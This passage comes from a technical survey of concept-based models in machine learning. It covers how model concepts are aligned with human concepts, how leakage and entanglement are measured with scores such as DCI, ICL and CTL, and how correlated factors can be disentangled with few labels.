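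The choice of blocks can hide the fault the definition is meant to detect. Suppose a researcher puts tumour grade and stage in one block, and the model stores their sum and difference. For a tumour of grade 2 and stage 3, it stores 5 and −1. The translation is invertible and requires only arithmetic, so the model passes, even though neither number is the grade or the stage. If all of a person's concepts were in one block, the model could mix any of them and still pass. Block-wise alignment is therefore informative only if the blocks follow distinctions that matter to the user. Doctors treat grade and stage as separate facts, so the two belong in separate blocks.

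### Concepts that cause one another

Turning one knob can also move another, as with the temperature and colour of a metal bar. Marconato and colleagues use this example for their most general case, in which the model stores the temperature in Celsius and Fahrenheit and also stores the colour. With illustrative values, an aligned model should respond like this:

| What the person does | Celsius variable | Fahrenheit variable | Colour variable |
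|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the bar alone | 20 | 68 | grey |
| Heats the bar to 900 °C | 900 | 1,652 | red |
| Paints the cold bar blue | 20 | 68 | blue |
| Heats the bar to 900 °C and keeps it blue | 900 | 1,652 | blue |

Heating the bar changes all three variables. This doesn't violate the no-mixing condition, because the colour variable changes only when the bar's actual colour does. Painting the bar changes the colour variable alone. The intervention in the last row would be hard to carry out in a workshop, but it isolates the colour variable. When the person controls the colour directly, the temperature no longer influences it, so the colour variable should stay at blue however hot the bar becomes.

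Heating the bar wouldn't be a good enough test on its own, since a faulty "colour" variable that really tracked temperature would also change. Painting the cold bar reveals the fault, because the bar's colour changes and the faulty variable doesn't.

Marconato and colleagues prove that block-wise alignment is enough to produce the pattern in the table. The model doesn't need to contain a link from temperature to colour, because the metal's temperature already affects its colour in the photograph.

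### Changing the model instead of the metal

In all of these tests, the person changes the bar and the model processes a new photograph. A person can also change the model directly by setting its temperature variable to 900. In a standard CBM, the colour variable then stays grey because nothing in the model connects the two. Each concept is aligned when the person changes the bar, but the model incorrectly predicts that this bar would still be grey if it were hot.

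Marconato and colleagues therefore define a stronger property, *aligned causal abstraction*. It requires two calculations to agree:

- Start with the person's concepts. Set the temperature to 900 °C, use the person's knowledge of cause and effect to work out the new colour, and translate both into the model's variables. The result is 900 and red.
- Start with the model. Translate "900 °C" into the model's temperature variable, set it to that value, and let the model's own causal links determine the rest. In a standard CBM, the result is 900 and grey.

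The results must agree for every possible change to the person's concepts, and the translation between the two sets of concepts must be block-aligned. This matters most when the user can't change the input and look again. A doctor can't raise a tumour's grade and take another scan, so they have to rely on the links inside the model to find out what would follow from a higher grade.

Even when a model and a user agree about causes, how the model should respond when the user changes a concept's value depends on whether the user is reporting a fact or imagining a change. If the user corrects the colour of an unpainted metal bar from grey to red, the model should raise its estimate of the temperature, because a red bar is probably hot. If the user imagines painting a cold bar red, the estimate should stay the same.

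The requirement that a person can follow the translation is essential. Earlier definitions of causal abstraction didn't include it. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that if the translation can be arbitrarily complicated, then under fairly weak assumptions any neural network can be matched to any algorithm. They also matched untrained language models to an algorithm for working out who receives something in a sentence. When they tested the match by swapping internal values between sentences, the output changed as the algorithm predicted 100% of the time, even though an untrained model can't do the task.

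Requiring the translation to be linear avoids the problem, but a linear translation may miss information that the network stores in another form. Sutter and colleagues conclude that there is no principled way to balance a translation's complexity against its accuracy. Their proof concerns algorithms, not named concepts, but alignment faces a similar difficulty because it depends on an equally imprecise idea of what a person can follow.

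*Abstraction Alignment* (2024) makes a more limited comparison, between a model's outputs and a graph in which people have recorded how concepts relate. The comparison can show that a model groups concepts differently from its users, but it uses the outputs as a stand-in for the model's internal representation.

### A rival definition based on shared reasoning

In *Foundations of Interpretable Models*, Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025) offer a definition they consider simpler. A model is interpretable to a user if translating its prediction into familiar terms always gives the same answer the user would reach by translating its inputs and reasoning without the model. If the answers match only for some inputs, the model is partly interpretable.

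Checking a model's prediction for every input is impossible in practice. An image of 100 black-or-white pixels has $2^{100}$ possible versions, about $10^{30}$. If the prediction depends only on ten yes-or-no concepts, there are 1,024 combinations to check. This check is useful only if the translation of each concept is correct.

Barbiero and colleagues give an example of a model that reasons as the user does but whose concepts have the wrong names. The model predicts whether a digit is even, using two concepts with Latin names, "unum" (one) and "nulla" (zero). Its "unum" variable responds to zeros and its "nulla" variable to ones. If the user translates "unum" as zero and "nulla" as one, the user and the model both reach the right answer. A user who took the names literally would misread every explanation.

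Shared reasoning therefore addresses failures in the step from concepts to prediction, while alignment addresses failures in the meaning of each concept. Marconato and colleagues' definition of alignment also allows a model's variables to be in any order, so it doesn't guarantee that their names are right. But a user who varied the concepts would discover swapped names, because only the variable called "unum" would respond to the concept "zero". Barbiero and colleagues recommend using concept labels to set the translation between variables and concepts during training, or using a probe to find it afterwards.

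### Why aligned concepts do not leak

Marconato and colleagues also use their definition to explain leakage. Their example uses dSprites, a set of images of white shapes on a black background. An encoder learns the shape and size of each object from images where the object is always centred. Researchers then move the objects towards the edges and train a second model to predict, from the shape and size variables alone, whether an object is nearer the top right or the bottom left corner. If its predictions are better than chance, the variables must contain information about position.

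In general, let $M$ be the model's variables, $R$ the concepts they aren't meant to represent, and $Y$ a label that depends only on $R$. The researchers set $R$ independently of everything else, which removes any correlation in the data. The leakage, $\Lambda$, is then how much better the best possible predictor does with access to $M$ than without it, measured by the average logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct label. Marconato and colleagues prove that

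$$I(M;Y) \le \Lambda \le I(R;Y).$$

Leakage is therefore at least as large as the information that the variables carry about the label, and no larger than the information that the omitted concepts carry about the label.

If the variables are aligned, the leakage is zero. Aligned variables for shape and size depend only on shape, size and unrelated noise. The researchers choose the position without regard to shape or size, so the position is independent of the variables. The label depends only on the position, so it is also independent of the variables, and no predictor can use them to beat chance.

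This also suggests what went wrong in Mahinpei and colleagues' experiment with handwritten digits. Both concepts were false for every image, so aligned scores would have varied only by random noise and could not have helped tell odd digits from even ones. Marconato and colleagues argue that leakage occurs because the model fails to separate the concepts, while other researchers blame it on storing yes-or-no concepts as decimals. Marconato and colleagues consider decimals harmless if each one depends only on its own concept.

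The absence of leakage doesn't prove alignment. Information about the label can reach the variables only through the omitted concepts, and processing a signal can't add information to it, so

$$I(M;Y) \le I(M;R).$$

The variables can contain information about the omitted concepts that doesn't help predict a particular label. Suppose the objects are spread evenly over the image and the "shape" variable encodes how near each one is to the top left corner. That distance doesn't help predict whether the object is nearer the top right or the bottom left, so a test with that label would find no leakage. A researcher would need to try several labels or measure the information about position directly.

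The proof assumes that the concepts can change separately. If the omitted concept is the temperature of a metal bar, an aligned colour variable will help predict any label that depends on temperature, because hot metal glows. The test would then indicate leakage even though the colour variable is aligned.

Espinosa Zarlenga's definition of leakage between concepts avoids this problem, because it compares the model's variable with the true concept. An aligned colour variable is a noisy copy of the true colour, so it can't carry more information about temperature than the true colour does. Likewise, in the earlier example, an aligned grade score can carry at most 0.53 bits about stage, the amount the true grade carries.

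As a grade score becomes more accurate, the information it carries about stage can rise towards that limit without any fault in the model. Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2022), who introduced a simpler version of the definition in *GlanceNets*, observed that when concepts are dependent, a closer match to one carries more information about the others. They gave this as the reason more concept labels can't prevent leakage. If leakage means only the information beyond what the true concept carries, this observation alone isn't evidence against labels.

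Alignment on familiar images also doesn't guarantee alignment on new ones. In the dSprites example, the encoder had only processed objects in the centre, and it stopped separating shape from position when objects moved to the edges. The proof therefore applies only to the kinds of input on which the model is aligned.

### How much depends on the person

Marconato and colleagues acknowledge that alignment isn't enough for understanding. A doctor may misread an explanation made of perfectly aligned concepts because she is tired, or because the explanation lists fifty concepts.

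A model's concepts don't need to match a person's perfectly. People often communicate well without agreeing exactly on what their words mean, so a small mismatch may do no harm. How much mismatch is acceptable depends on how the model is used. Only the concepts that appear in explanations need to match. For example, users of a model that judges whether apples are ripe need its concept of red to match theirs, but its concept of blue may never appear in an explanation.

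The requirement that translations be simulatable is harder to apply, because it depends on what the user knows and how much they can keep in mind. An engineer may find distance and angle as natural as horizontal and vertical position, while another user may find them confusing. Marconato and colleagues suggest testing this with user studies, and they call the question of which concepts can share a block fundamentally psychological. Two researchers could therefore agree on every measurement of a model but disagree about whether it is aligned, because they have different users in mind.

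Users also differ in what they mean by ordinary words. Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, recruited 1,799 people in the United States and asked each to compare one animal or politician with others. A typical question was whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin. Each person answered 36 such questions twice. The two answers matched 88% of the time, so most people weren't guessing. But two people chosen at random agreed only 50% of the time. After allowing for inconsistent answers, the researchers estimated that even common nouns have at least ten to thirty measurably different meanings in the population.

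This probably overstates the problem for concept-based models. Two people can disagree about whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin and still pick out the same birds as finches, and picking out examples is closer to what a concept encoder does. Crowd workers' disagreement about whether a bird's belly was red or rufous is more direct evidence of the problem. A majority vote turns their answers into a single label, and a model that matches that label may not match any particular user's concept.

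Marti and colleagues also asked participants how many people out of 100 would give the same answer as they did. Participants consistently guessed too high. Users may likewise assume that a model's "red" is the same as theirs. If they do, they are unlikely to notice a mismatch unless someone tests for it.

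## How can entanglement be measured when the concepts really are correlated?

When concepts are correlated, a model that detects them accurately will have concepts that share information. The simplest test for mixed concepts, which measures this shared information and treats anything above zero as a fault, would therefore penalise an accurate model. Suppose again that tumour grade and stage agree in 90% of patients, so that 90% of late-stage tumours are high-grade, compared with 10% of early-stage ones. A grade detector that shared no information with stage would have to mark the same fraction of both groups as high-grade, and would be wrong about at least 40% of patients whatever that fraction was.

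A useful score therefore has to compare the model with the true concepts. If two balanced yes-or-no concepts agree with probability $p$, they share

$$I = 1 + p\log_2 p + (1-p)\log_2(1-p) \text{ bits.}$$

True grade and stage share about 0.53 bits of information, and so do the outputs of two perfect detectors. If a model's predicted grade and stage agree in 98% of patients, they share about 0.86 bits. The real correlation doesn't explain the extra 0.33 bits.

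Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Guardians?*, use this to test the scores themselves. A score should stay the same if the correlation between the true factors changes but the way the model encodes them does not. Several popular scores fail this test.

### Scores that work best with independent factors

The DCI disentanglement score (the letters stand for disentanglement, completeness and informativeness) measures whether each component of a model is useful for predicting only one concept. As Debole and colleagues describe it, a researcher trains a non-linear model, such as a random forest, to predict the true concepts from the learned ones. The researcher then records how much each learned concept $i$ contributed to predicting each true concept $j$. If $P_{ij}$ is the share of component $i$'s usefulness that goes to concept $j$, its score is

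$$D_i = 1 + \sum_{j=1}^{k} P_{ij}\log_k P_{ij}.$$

A component that helps with only one concept scores 1, and a component that helps equally with all $k$ scores 0. With two concepts, the score falls steeply, to 0.71 for a 95% to 5% split and 0.28 for an 80% to 20% split. The overall score is a weighted average across components, and computing it requires only a set of images with concept labels.

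Correlation can bias this score in either direction. Suppose the grade detector is perfect but the stage detector is right only 85% of the time. Grade matches stage in 90% of patients, so the forest will rely heavily on the grade score to predict stage, and the perfect grade detector will be rated poorly because the stage detector is weak. Now suppose the stage detector is perfect but the grade score leaks information about stage. The forest can predict stage from the stage detector alone, so it may never use the leaked information, and the leak can go undetected.

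Joshi and colleagues tested such scores on representations they built from formulas instead of training, so any failure had to come from the score. When a representation mixed its factors linearly, DCI fell close to zero even though the representation had lost no information. When they gave a mixed representation more components, DCI rose from about 0.42 with 1.5 components per factor to about 0.80 with ten, although the factors were still mixed.

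Joshi and colleagues found a worse problem with the mean correlation coefficient, which pairs each factor with one component and averages the correlations. A component that blends two uncorrelated factors equally has a correlation of 0.71 with each. If the factors correlate at 0.8, as grade and stage do here, that rises to 0.95, and the blend looks almost like a copy of either one. They prove that the score approaches 1 for mixed representations as the correlation between factors approaches 1. The score can also be high by chance, and it reached 0.83 for purely random components when there were half as many components as samples. They recommend reporting the score of a random representation alongside that of the real one.

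A third common score, $R^2$, measures how well a linear model can recover the factors from the representation. It stayed stable when the factors were correlated, but it doesn't measure mixing, because a linear model can recover factors that are thoroughly mixed. The study covers only continuous factors and artificial representations, so it is unclear how far its figures apply to trained models with yes-or-no concepts.

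Suter and colleagues' interventional robustness score (2019) avoids the correlation by changing one concept at a time. To score a grade detector, a researcher fixes the grade, changes the stage and records the largest shift in the detector's average output. The researcher averages this shift over the possible grades, divides the average by the largest shift that any change can produce, and subtracts the result from 1.

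The leaky grade detector described earlier output 0.95 or 0.75 for high-grade tumours, depending on their stage. With stage evenly split, the average output is 0.85, so fixing the stage shifts it by 0.10, and the shift is the same for low-grade tumours. The largest shift from the overall average of 0.5 is 0.45, so the detector scores $1 - 0.10/0.45 \approx 0.78$. A detector with no mixing would score 1.

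This score is close to the no-mixing condition in the definition of alignment, but it requires images in which one concept changes alone. For tumours, researchers would have to rely on patients whose grade and stage don't match, and only 50 in every thousand have a high-grade, early-stage tumour. The score also depends only on averages, so it misses cases where the stage changes how variable a detector's output is but not its average.

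### Impurity scores

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues proposed two scores for concept-based models in 2023. The oracle impurity score compares the learned concepts with the true ones. For each pair of concepts, a small network learns to predict the true value of concept $j$ from the model's representation of concept $i$. Its AUC goes into a table, $\pi(\hat c, c)$. A matching table, $\pi(c, c)$, contains the AUCs achieved from the true value of concept $i$. The score measures the distance between the tables:

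$$\text{OIS} = \frac{2}{k}\,\lVert \pi(\hat c, c) - \pi(c, c)\rVert_F,$$

where the double bars mean the square root of the sum of squared differences. True grade predicts stage with an AUC of 0.90, while the leaky grade score predicts it with an AUC of 1. If the stage detector is perfect, the oracle impurity score is 0.10.

The niche impurity score can reveal leakage that is spread over several components and doesn't show in any single pair. It sets aside the components most closely tied to a concept and measures how well the others together predict that concept. However, it doesn't subtract what the true concepts would predict, so correlated concepts raise the score even if every detector is perfect.

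Parisini and colleagues criticise both scores. The oracle score requires training $k(k-1)$ networks, which means 12,432 for the 112 concepts of CUB. Retraining these networks on the same model gave such different results that they often couldn't tell a leaky model from a clean one. The oracle score also doesn't measure leakage about the label. Both scores were well above zero for "hard" CBMs, which Parisini and colleagues say can't leak by definition. These models train the encoder and label predictor independently and pass only yes-or-no values between them.

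That last argument is weaker than it looks, because a hard CBM can still mix concepts through its mistakes. For example, a yes-or-no grade detector that responds only to stage carries one bit about stage, while true grade carries 0.53 bits. Independent training only removes the incentive to add information for the label predictor. The instability of the oracle score is a stronger objection.

### The concepts-task and interconcept leakage scores

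Parisini and colleagues propose replacing these scores with two based directly on mutual information. Both scale the shared information by how uncertain the variables are. For two concepts, the scaled figure is

$$N(a,b) = \frac{I(a;b)}{\sqrt{H(a)\,H(b)}}.$$

The interconcept leakage score, ICL, is the amount by which this figure is higher for the model's predictions than for the true concepts, or zero if it isn't higher:

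$$\text{ICL}_{ij} = \max\bigl(0,\; N(\hat c_i, \hat c_j) - N(c_i, c_j)\bigr).$$

Dividing by the uncertainties keeps the score between 0 and 1. In the example where predicted grade and stage agree 98% of the time, each variable has an uncertainty of 1 bit, so the division changes nothing and the score is 0.33. The division matters for rare concepts. Two concepts that each appear in 10% of images have only 0.47 bits of uncertainty each, so an excess of 0.1 bits gives a score of 0.21.

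The concepts-task leakage score, CTL, makes the same comparison for the label:

$$\text{CTL}_i = \frac{\max\bigl(0,\; I(\hat c_i; y) - I(c_i; y)\bigr)}{H(y)}.$$

Suppose patients receive intensive treatment only if their tumour is both high-grade and late-stage. The true grade removes 76% of the uncertainty about treatment. A leaky grade score that also encodes the stage removes all of it, so its CTL is 1 − 0.76 = 0.24.

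Both scores require a test set with true concept values, and CTL also requires the label, but neither requires training additional networks. Concept scores are continuous, so Parisini and colleagues estimate the information from the distances between neighbouring data points. Averaging over concepts gives one figure per model, and the figures for individual concepts indicate which corrections are risky. The researchers conclude that one model leaks more than another only if at least one score is clearly higher and the other isn't clearly lower, so they can't rank two models when the scores clearly disagree.

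### Comparing a prediction with another prediction or with the truth

ICL compares the model's prediction of one concept with its prediction of another. The oracle impurity score and Espinosa Zarlenga's definition of leakage instead compare the prediction of one concept with the true value of another, which can give a different result.

Suppose that predicted grade and stage agree 98% of the time because the stage detector is perfect and the grade detector follows the stage in 80 of the 100 mismatched cases. ICL is 0.33 for the pair, but it doesn't show which detector is at fault. Comparing each prediction with the true value of the other concept shows that it is the grade detector. Predicted grade carries 0.86 bits of information about true stage, 0.33 more than it should, while predicted stage carries the correct 0.53 bits about true grade.

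Comparing two predictions can also falsely indicate entanglement. Suppose two concepts are unrelated and balanced, but half the images are so blurred that both detectors output "absent". Because both detectors fail on the same images, their predictions share about 0.07 bits, for an ICL of 0.09, even though neither prediction carries any information about the true value of the other concept.

For concept embedding models, which represent each concept as a vector, Parisini and colleagues switch to true values so that only one of the two quantities is a vector, because estimates of mutual information become less reliable as the number of dimensions grows. They also stop subtracting the mutual information between the true concepts, because estimates for vectors and for single values have different biases. The result includes the real correlation, so it is only useful for comparing models trained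 on the same data.

### Conditioning on the true concepts

Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, take a different approach. They measure how much the predicted concepts reveal about the label to someone who already knows all the true concepts:

$$I(y; \hat c \mid c) = H(y \mid c) - H(y \mid \hat c, c).$$

Leakage can be estimated by training one classifier to predict the label from the true concepts and another to predict it from the true and predicted concepts together. The estimate is the second classifier's improvement over the first in the average log probability of the correct label. The classifiers' confidence has to match how often they are right, so it is adjusted on separate data.

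Conditioning can detect leakage that subtraction hides. By a standard identity,

$$I(\hat c_i; c_j) - I(c_i; c_j) = I(\hat c_i; c_j \mid c_i) - I(c_i; c_j \mid \hat c_i).$$

Subtraction therefore gives the information the prediction adds minus the information it loses. For example, a "grade" detector could respond only to stage and match the true stage in only 90% of patients. It would carry 0.53 bits about stage, the same as true grade does, so the excess would be zero. But among patients with the same true grade, its output would still carry 0.21 bits about stage. Parisini and colleagues treat a negative difference as a sign of poor concept learning rather than leakage, but a detector can have both faults.

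Makonnen and colleagues use conditioning only when measuring information about the label, so their measure can miss mixing between the listed concepts, though it detects information from outside the concept set. In the treatment example, grade and stage together determine the label. Once both are known, the leaky grade score adds no information about the label, and the measure is zero. If stage isn't among the model's concepts, the measure is 0.23 bits.

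The researchers tested the measure on artificial data in which they controlled how much irrelevant information entered the "predicted" concepts. They tried 30 levels of this leakage, with 500 to 10,000 data points and 50 or 200 concepts. The estimates followed the true trend in nearly all settings, most reliably with XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees. Some estimates in the smallest settings were negative, although the true value cannot be, so the trend is more trustworthy than any single estimate. Tests on trained CBMs are preliminary.

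Debole and colleagues use a simpler measure of leakage about the label. They rank the concepts by how strongly their true values correlate with the label. Starting with the weakest, they add concepts one at a time and train two linear classifiers at each step, one on the true values and one on the predicted values. The measure is the average amount by which the classifier trained on predicted values does better, rescaled so that its maximum is 1. A linear classifier can't use every form of extra information, so the measure may miss some leakage.

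The table applies several scores to the same invented case, with the leaky grade score, a perfect stage detector and the treatment label.

| Score | Value | Value with no mixing | Data needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interventional robustness, grade only | 0.78 | 1 | Images in which one concept changes alone |
| Oracle impurity | 0.10 | 0 | Concept labels |
| Interconcept leakage | 0.29 | 0 | Concept labels |
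| Concepts-task leakage, average | 0.12 | 0 | Concept and task labels |
| Conditional information, both concepts listed | 0 bits | 0 bits | Concept and task labels |
| Conditional information, only grade listed | 0.23 bits | 0 bits | Concept and task labels |

The grade score carries 0.47 bits too much information about stage, but the interconcept score is only 0.29. The leaky score takes four values instead of two, which raises its uncertainty to 1.47 bits, and the formula divides by the square root of that figure. The measures have no shared scale, so a score of 0.10 on one doesn't mean less leakage than 0.29 on another.

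### Do the scores predict what happens after corrections?

Leakage matters partly because it can make correct interventions fail. Parisini and colleagues therefore checked their scores against an intervention score, which is the accuracy of a label predictor trained on the true concepts minus the accuracy of the model's own label predictor when given the same true concepts. A large difference means the model's predictor depends on something other than the concepts.

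Models with the same accuracy can have very different intervention scores. On 3dshapes, a set of rendered objects, two CBMs trained jointly with concept weights $\lambda$ of 0.1 and 0.01 both predicted the concepts and labels perfectly. When given the true concepts, the model with $\lambda = 0.1$ lost no accuracy compared with the reference predictor, while the model with $\lambda = 0.01$ lost 67 percentage points.

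The researchers then trained CBMs with different amounts of concept supervision on eight datasets and calculated the correlation between each leakage score and the intervention score. A correlation of 1 would be perfect. HAM10K is a set of skin-lesion images, and TabularToy contains artificial tables of numbers.

| Dataset | Relation between true concepts | CTL | ICL | Oracle impurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
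| TabularToy | Weaker | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.49 |
| TabularToy | Stronger | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.27 |
| dSprites | Weaker | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| dSprites | Stronger | 0.67 | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| 3dshapes | Weaker | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| 3dshapes | Stronger | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| CUB | As in the photographs | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| HAM10K | As in the images | 0.49 | 0.41 | −0.06 |

Parisini and colleagues conclude that both of their scores systematically outperform the oracle score. The table supports this for CTL, whose correlation was higher than the oracle score's on all eight datasets and statistically significant on each. The evidence for ICL is weaker, since its correlation was slightly below the oracle score's on three datasets and significant at the usual 5% level on five. CTL may do better partly because the intervention score also measures accuracy on the label.

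All three scores tracked interventions less well when the true concepts were more strongly related, possibly because stronger correlation limits how large the excess can be. For example, a "grade" detector that responds only to stage carries 1 bit of information about stage. Its excess is 1 bit if grade and stage are independent, 0.47 bits if they agree 90% of the time and 0.14 bits if they agree 98% of the time. Because the same fault produces a smaller score in more correlated data, a low ICL on such data is weak evidence that the model is sound. For the same reason, ICL doesn't fully pass Joshi and colleagues' test.

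The intervention score is also an imperfect standard. Parisini and colleagues note that poor performance after corrections always indicates leakage in a CBM, but good performance doesn't rule it out.

They also used their scores to look for causes of leakage. Leakage fell as the weight on the concept loss increased, but it never reached zero. At weights above about 10, training often failed or leakage rose again. Removing some of the concepts needed for the task increased leakage in 14 of 15 comparisons, and using a linear label predictor for a nonlinear task increased it in 7 of 9. A label predictor that is too simple can therefore encourage mixing even if the concepts are well chosen.

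### What the scores miss in other architectures

*Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) compares four designs on drawings of robots that belong to one of two invented types. The designs are a CBM, a concept embedding model, a probabilistic CBM, which represents each concept as a range of possible values, and an energy-based model, which learns how well images, concepts and labels fit together. The concepts are body parts, such as antennae or a round head. In the experiment below, the concept set covered only six of the ten foot shapes in the test images, so it lacked some of the information needed for the label.

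| Model | CTL | ICL | Accuracy before corrections | Accuracy with all selected concepts corrected | Change when given its own answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBM | 0.052 | 0.012 | 77.6% | 85.7% | 0.0 |
| Concept embedding model | 0.098 | 0.024 | 85.8% | 87.6% | −18.0 |
| Probabilistic CBM | 0.108 | 0.041 | 86.1% | 86.1% | −17.7 |
| Energy-based model | 0.002 | 0.000 | 74.0% | 84.3% | −6.0 |

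Among the top three models, those with higher leakage benefited less from corrections. This fits Parisini and colleagues' results, but the leakage scores come from a single training run, while the accuracies are averages over ten. The robots' body parts also combine freely, apart from the mutually exclusive foot shapes, so this comparison provides little evidence about strongly correlated concepts.

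The energy-based model scored near zero because, before any correction, it predicts the label from the image and not from its concepts. CTL and ICL measure only the information in the concept predictions, so they can't detect information that reaches the label by another route. A near-zero score is therefore reassuring only if the model predicts labels from its concepts alone.

The last column gives the results of a test that avoids this problem. Skirzyński and colleagues rounded the model's own concept predictions to yes or no and supplied them as if they were corrections. This left every yes-or-no answer the same, so any change in accuracy had to come from information beyond those answers. On the robots selected for correction, accuracy fell by 6 percentage points for the energy-based model and by about 18 for the concept embedding model and the probabilistic CBM. The standard CBM's accuracy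 did not fall, even though its leakage scores were above zero, because those scores include extra information whether or not the label predictor uses it. The test requires no concept labels, but it can't show whether the extra information concerns another concept or something the concept set leaves out.

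## Can correlated concepts be separated with few or no concept labels?

Labelling concepts is expensive. The 312 attributes in CUB required about 3.7 million yes-or-no labels, and a radiologist's time costs far more than a crowd worker's. Disentanglement methods could reduce this cost. They try to use images alone to recover the factors that produced them, such as an object's size and colour. A person then only has to name the factors.

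Most of these methods are versions of the variational autoencoder (VAE). Its encoder compresses each image into a few numbers, called latent variables, and its decoder reconstructs the image from them. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty when the latent variables deviate from the prior, a simple distribution chosen in advance. The usual prior treats the latent variables as independent, so it is a poor fit for correlated concepts such as tumour grade and stage.

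### Why unlabelled images are not enough

Even independent factors can't be recovered from unlabelled data without further assumptions, as Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*. Suppose every image shows a ball whose size $z_1$ and brightness $z_2$ are independent, and each follows the same bell curve (a standard normal distribution). Now define two blends:

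$$u_1 = \frac{z_1 + z_2}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad u_2 = \frac{z_1 - z_2}{\sqrt{2}}.$$

The blends are also independent and follow the same bell curve. A decoder can convert them back into size and brightness and draw exactly the same images with the same frequencies. The images therefore can't show whether a model should store size and brightness or the two blends.

The theorem extends this to any two or more independent variables with a continuous distribution. Infinitely many invertible transformations leave the distribution unchanged but make every new variable depend on every old one. To find the right variables, a method therefore needs an inductive bias (a built-in preference for some solutions over others) that suits the data.

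Network architectures do have such preferences, so the theorem doesn't settle what happens in practice. Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models, using six VAE-based methods on seven datasets, with six penalty strengths and 50 random seeds (starting points for the random numbers used in training). The choice of method explained 37% of the variation in disentanglement scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the seed accounted for the rest.

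Without labels, researchers couldn't compensate for unreliable training by selecting the good runs. Selecting by reconstruction error or similar measures didn't consistently yield disentangled models. Settings chosen on one dataset also didn't transfer well to another, where they matched or beat a randomly chosen model only 59.3% of the time, compared with 80.7% on the same dataset. Disentanglement scores require labels, so a method that trains without labels may still need them to choose which model to keep.

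### Correlation makes the wrong answer fit better

Variables that match the factors and variables that blend them fit the data equally well when the factors are independent, but a VAE with an independent prior fits correlated factors better with the blends, according to *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data* (Träuble, Creager and colleagues, 2020). The paper's example is body height and foot length. A model with one latent variable for each would generate tall people with small feet as often as tall people with large feet, which doesn't match the data. A model could match the data by storing overall size in one variable and foot size relative to height in the other.

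Their theorem assumes that the prior is independent, that the true factors are not, and that some smooth, invertible transformation turns the distribution of the factors into the prior. Under these conditions, a model can match the distribution of the images perfectly only if its variables are entangled.

To measure the effect, Träuble and colleagues sampled images from standard datasets so that two factors were correlated, then trained 2,880 models without labels. Their sampling formula implies correlations of roughly 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2. The table shows how hard the correlated pair was to separate, averaged over models, with higher scores being worse.

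| Correlated pair | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.2 | None | Typical uncorrelated pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3dshapes: object size and viewing angle | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| dSprites: orientation and horizontal position | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| MPI3D: two movements of a robot arm | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

Entanglement rose with correlation on all three datasets, but the rise was large only on 3dshapes. A correlation of 0.8, as between grade and stage in the earlier tumour example, can therefore entangle concepts severely or only slightly, depending on the data.

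On 3dshapes, models trained on strongly correlated data typically learned something close to the blends in the ball example. One latent variable changed size and angle together along the line of the correlation, and another changed them perpendicular to that line. The best of these models could still reconstruct combinations of size and angle that never occurred in training. It had mixed the information about the two factors without losing it, which suggests that a few labels might be enough to separate them.

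### Repairing the mixture with a few labels

Träuble and colleagues tried to separate two correlated concepts, size and angle, using 100 labelled images. They found the two latent variables that best predicted size and angle, fitted a linear regression from those variables to the true values, and replaced the variables with the regression's predictions. At a correlation of about 0.8, the entanglement score fell from 0.38 to 0.17. At 0.4, it fell from 0.26 to 0.10, close to the score of an uncorrelated pair. Using 10,000 labels instead of 100 only brought the score at 0.8 down to 0.15, so a shortage of labels doesn't explain the remaining entanglement.

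The repair fails if the model has spread the two factors over more than two latent variables. It also fails for factors with no natural order, such as object colour, although replacing the linear regression with a small neural network helps in these cases.

Pairs of images can take the place of labels. Träuble and colleagues trained a VAE on pairs that differed in a single factor, without labelling which one, and forced the latent variables estimated to be unchanged to take the same value for both images. This penalises blends such as $u_1$ and $u_2$, which both change when only the object's size changes, whereas a model that stores size separately has to change only one variable. These models often achieved a perfect disentanglement score, however strong the correlation. The pairs followed the same correlation, so a change in size was usually small. Neighbouring frames of a video could provide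 such pairs, for instance if a robot moves one joint at a time.

Even with labels for every factor, a model needs the right training goal. *Disentanglement and Generalization Under Correlation Shifts* (2021) found that such labels alone did not prevent parts of the representation from sharing information, and that minimising the mutual information between the parts reduced performance when the factors were correlated. The paper recommends conditional independence instead. For tumours, this would mean that the grade score should carry no information about stage among patients with the same true grade.

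In *Is Disentanglement all you need?*, Kazhdan, Dimanov and colleagues (2021) compared disentanglement and concept supervision on a range of tasks and found similar weaknesses in both. Leading methods of either kind could need a lot of data, and their results could depend on the task and on how the concepts were represented.

### Requiring only that every combination be possible

Two factors are independent if knowing one reveals nothing about the other. *Disentanglement of Correlated Factors via Hausdorff Factorized Support* (Roth, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2022) replaces independence with a weaker requirement, that every combination of values be possible, however rare. For example, cows usually stand on grass and camels on sand, but a cow can stand on sand.

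The set of values that can occur is called the support of a distribution, written $\mathcal{S}$. The requirement is that the support of all the factors together contains every combination of their individual values:

$$\mathcal{S}(z_1, \dots, z_k) = \mathcal{S}(z_1) \times \dots \times \mathcal{S}(z_k).$$

Independent factors always satisfy this, but correlated factors can satisfy it too.

Suppose two factors each range from 0 to 1 and every combination is possible. Plotted against each other, they fill a square, even if most points lie near the diagonal. If a model stores their sum and difference instead, the sum ranges from 0 to 2 and the difference from −1 to 1, but a sum of 2 can only occur with a difference of 0. The points then fill a diamond, and the empty corners of the box around it show that the model has mixed the factors.

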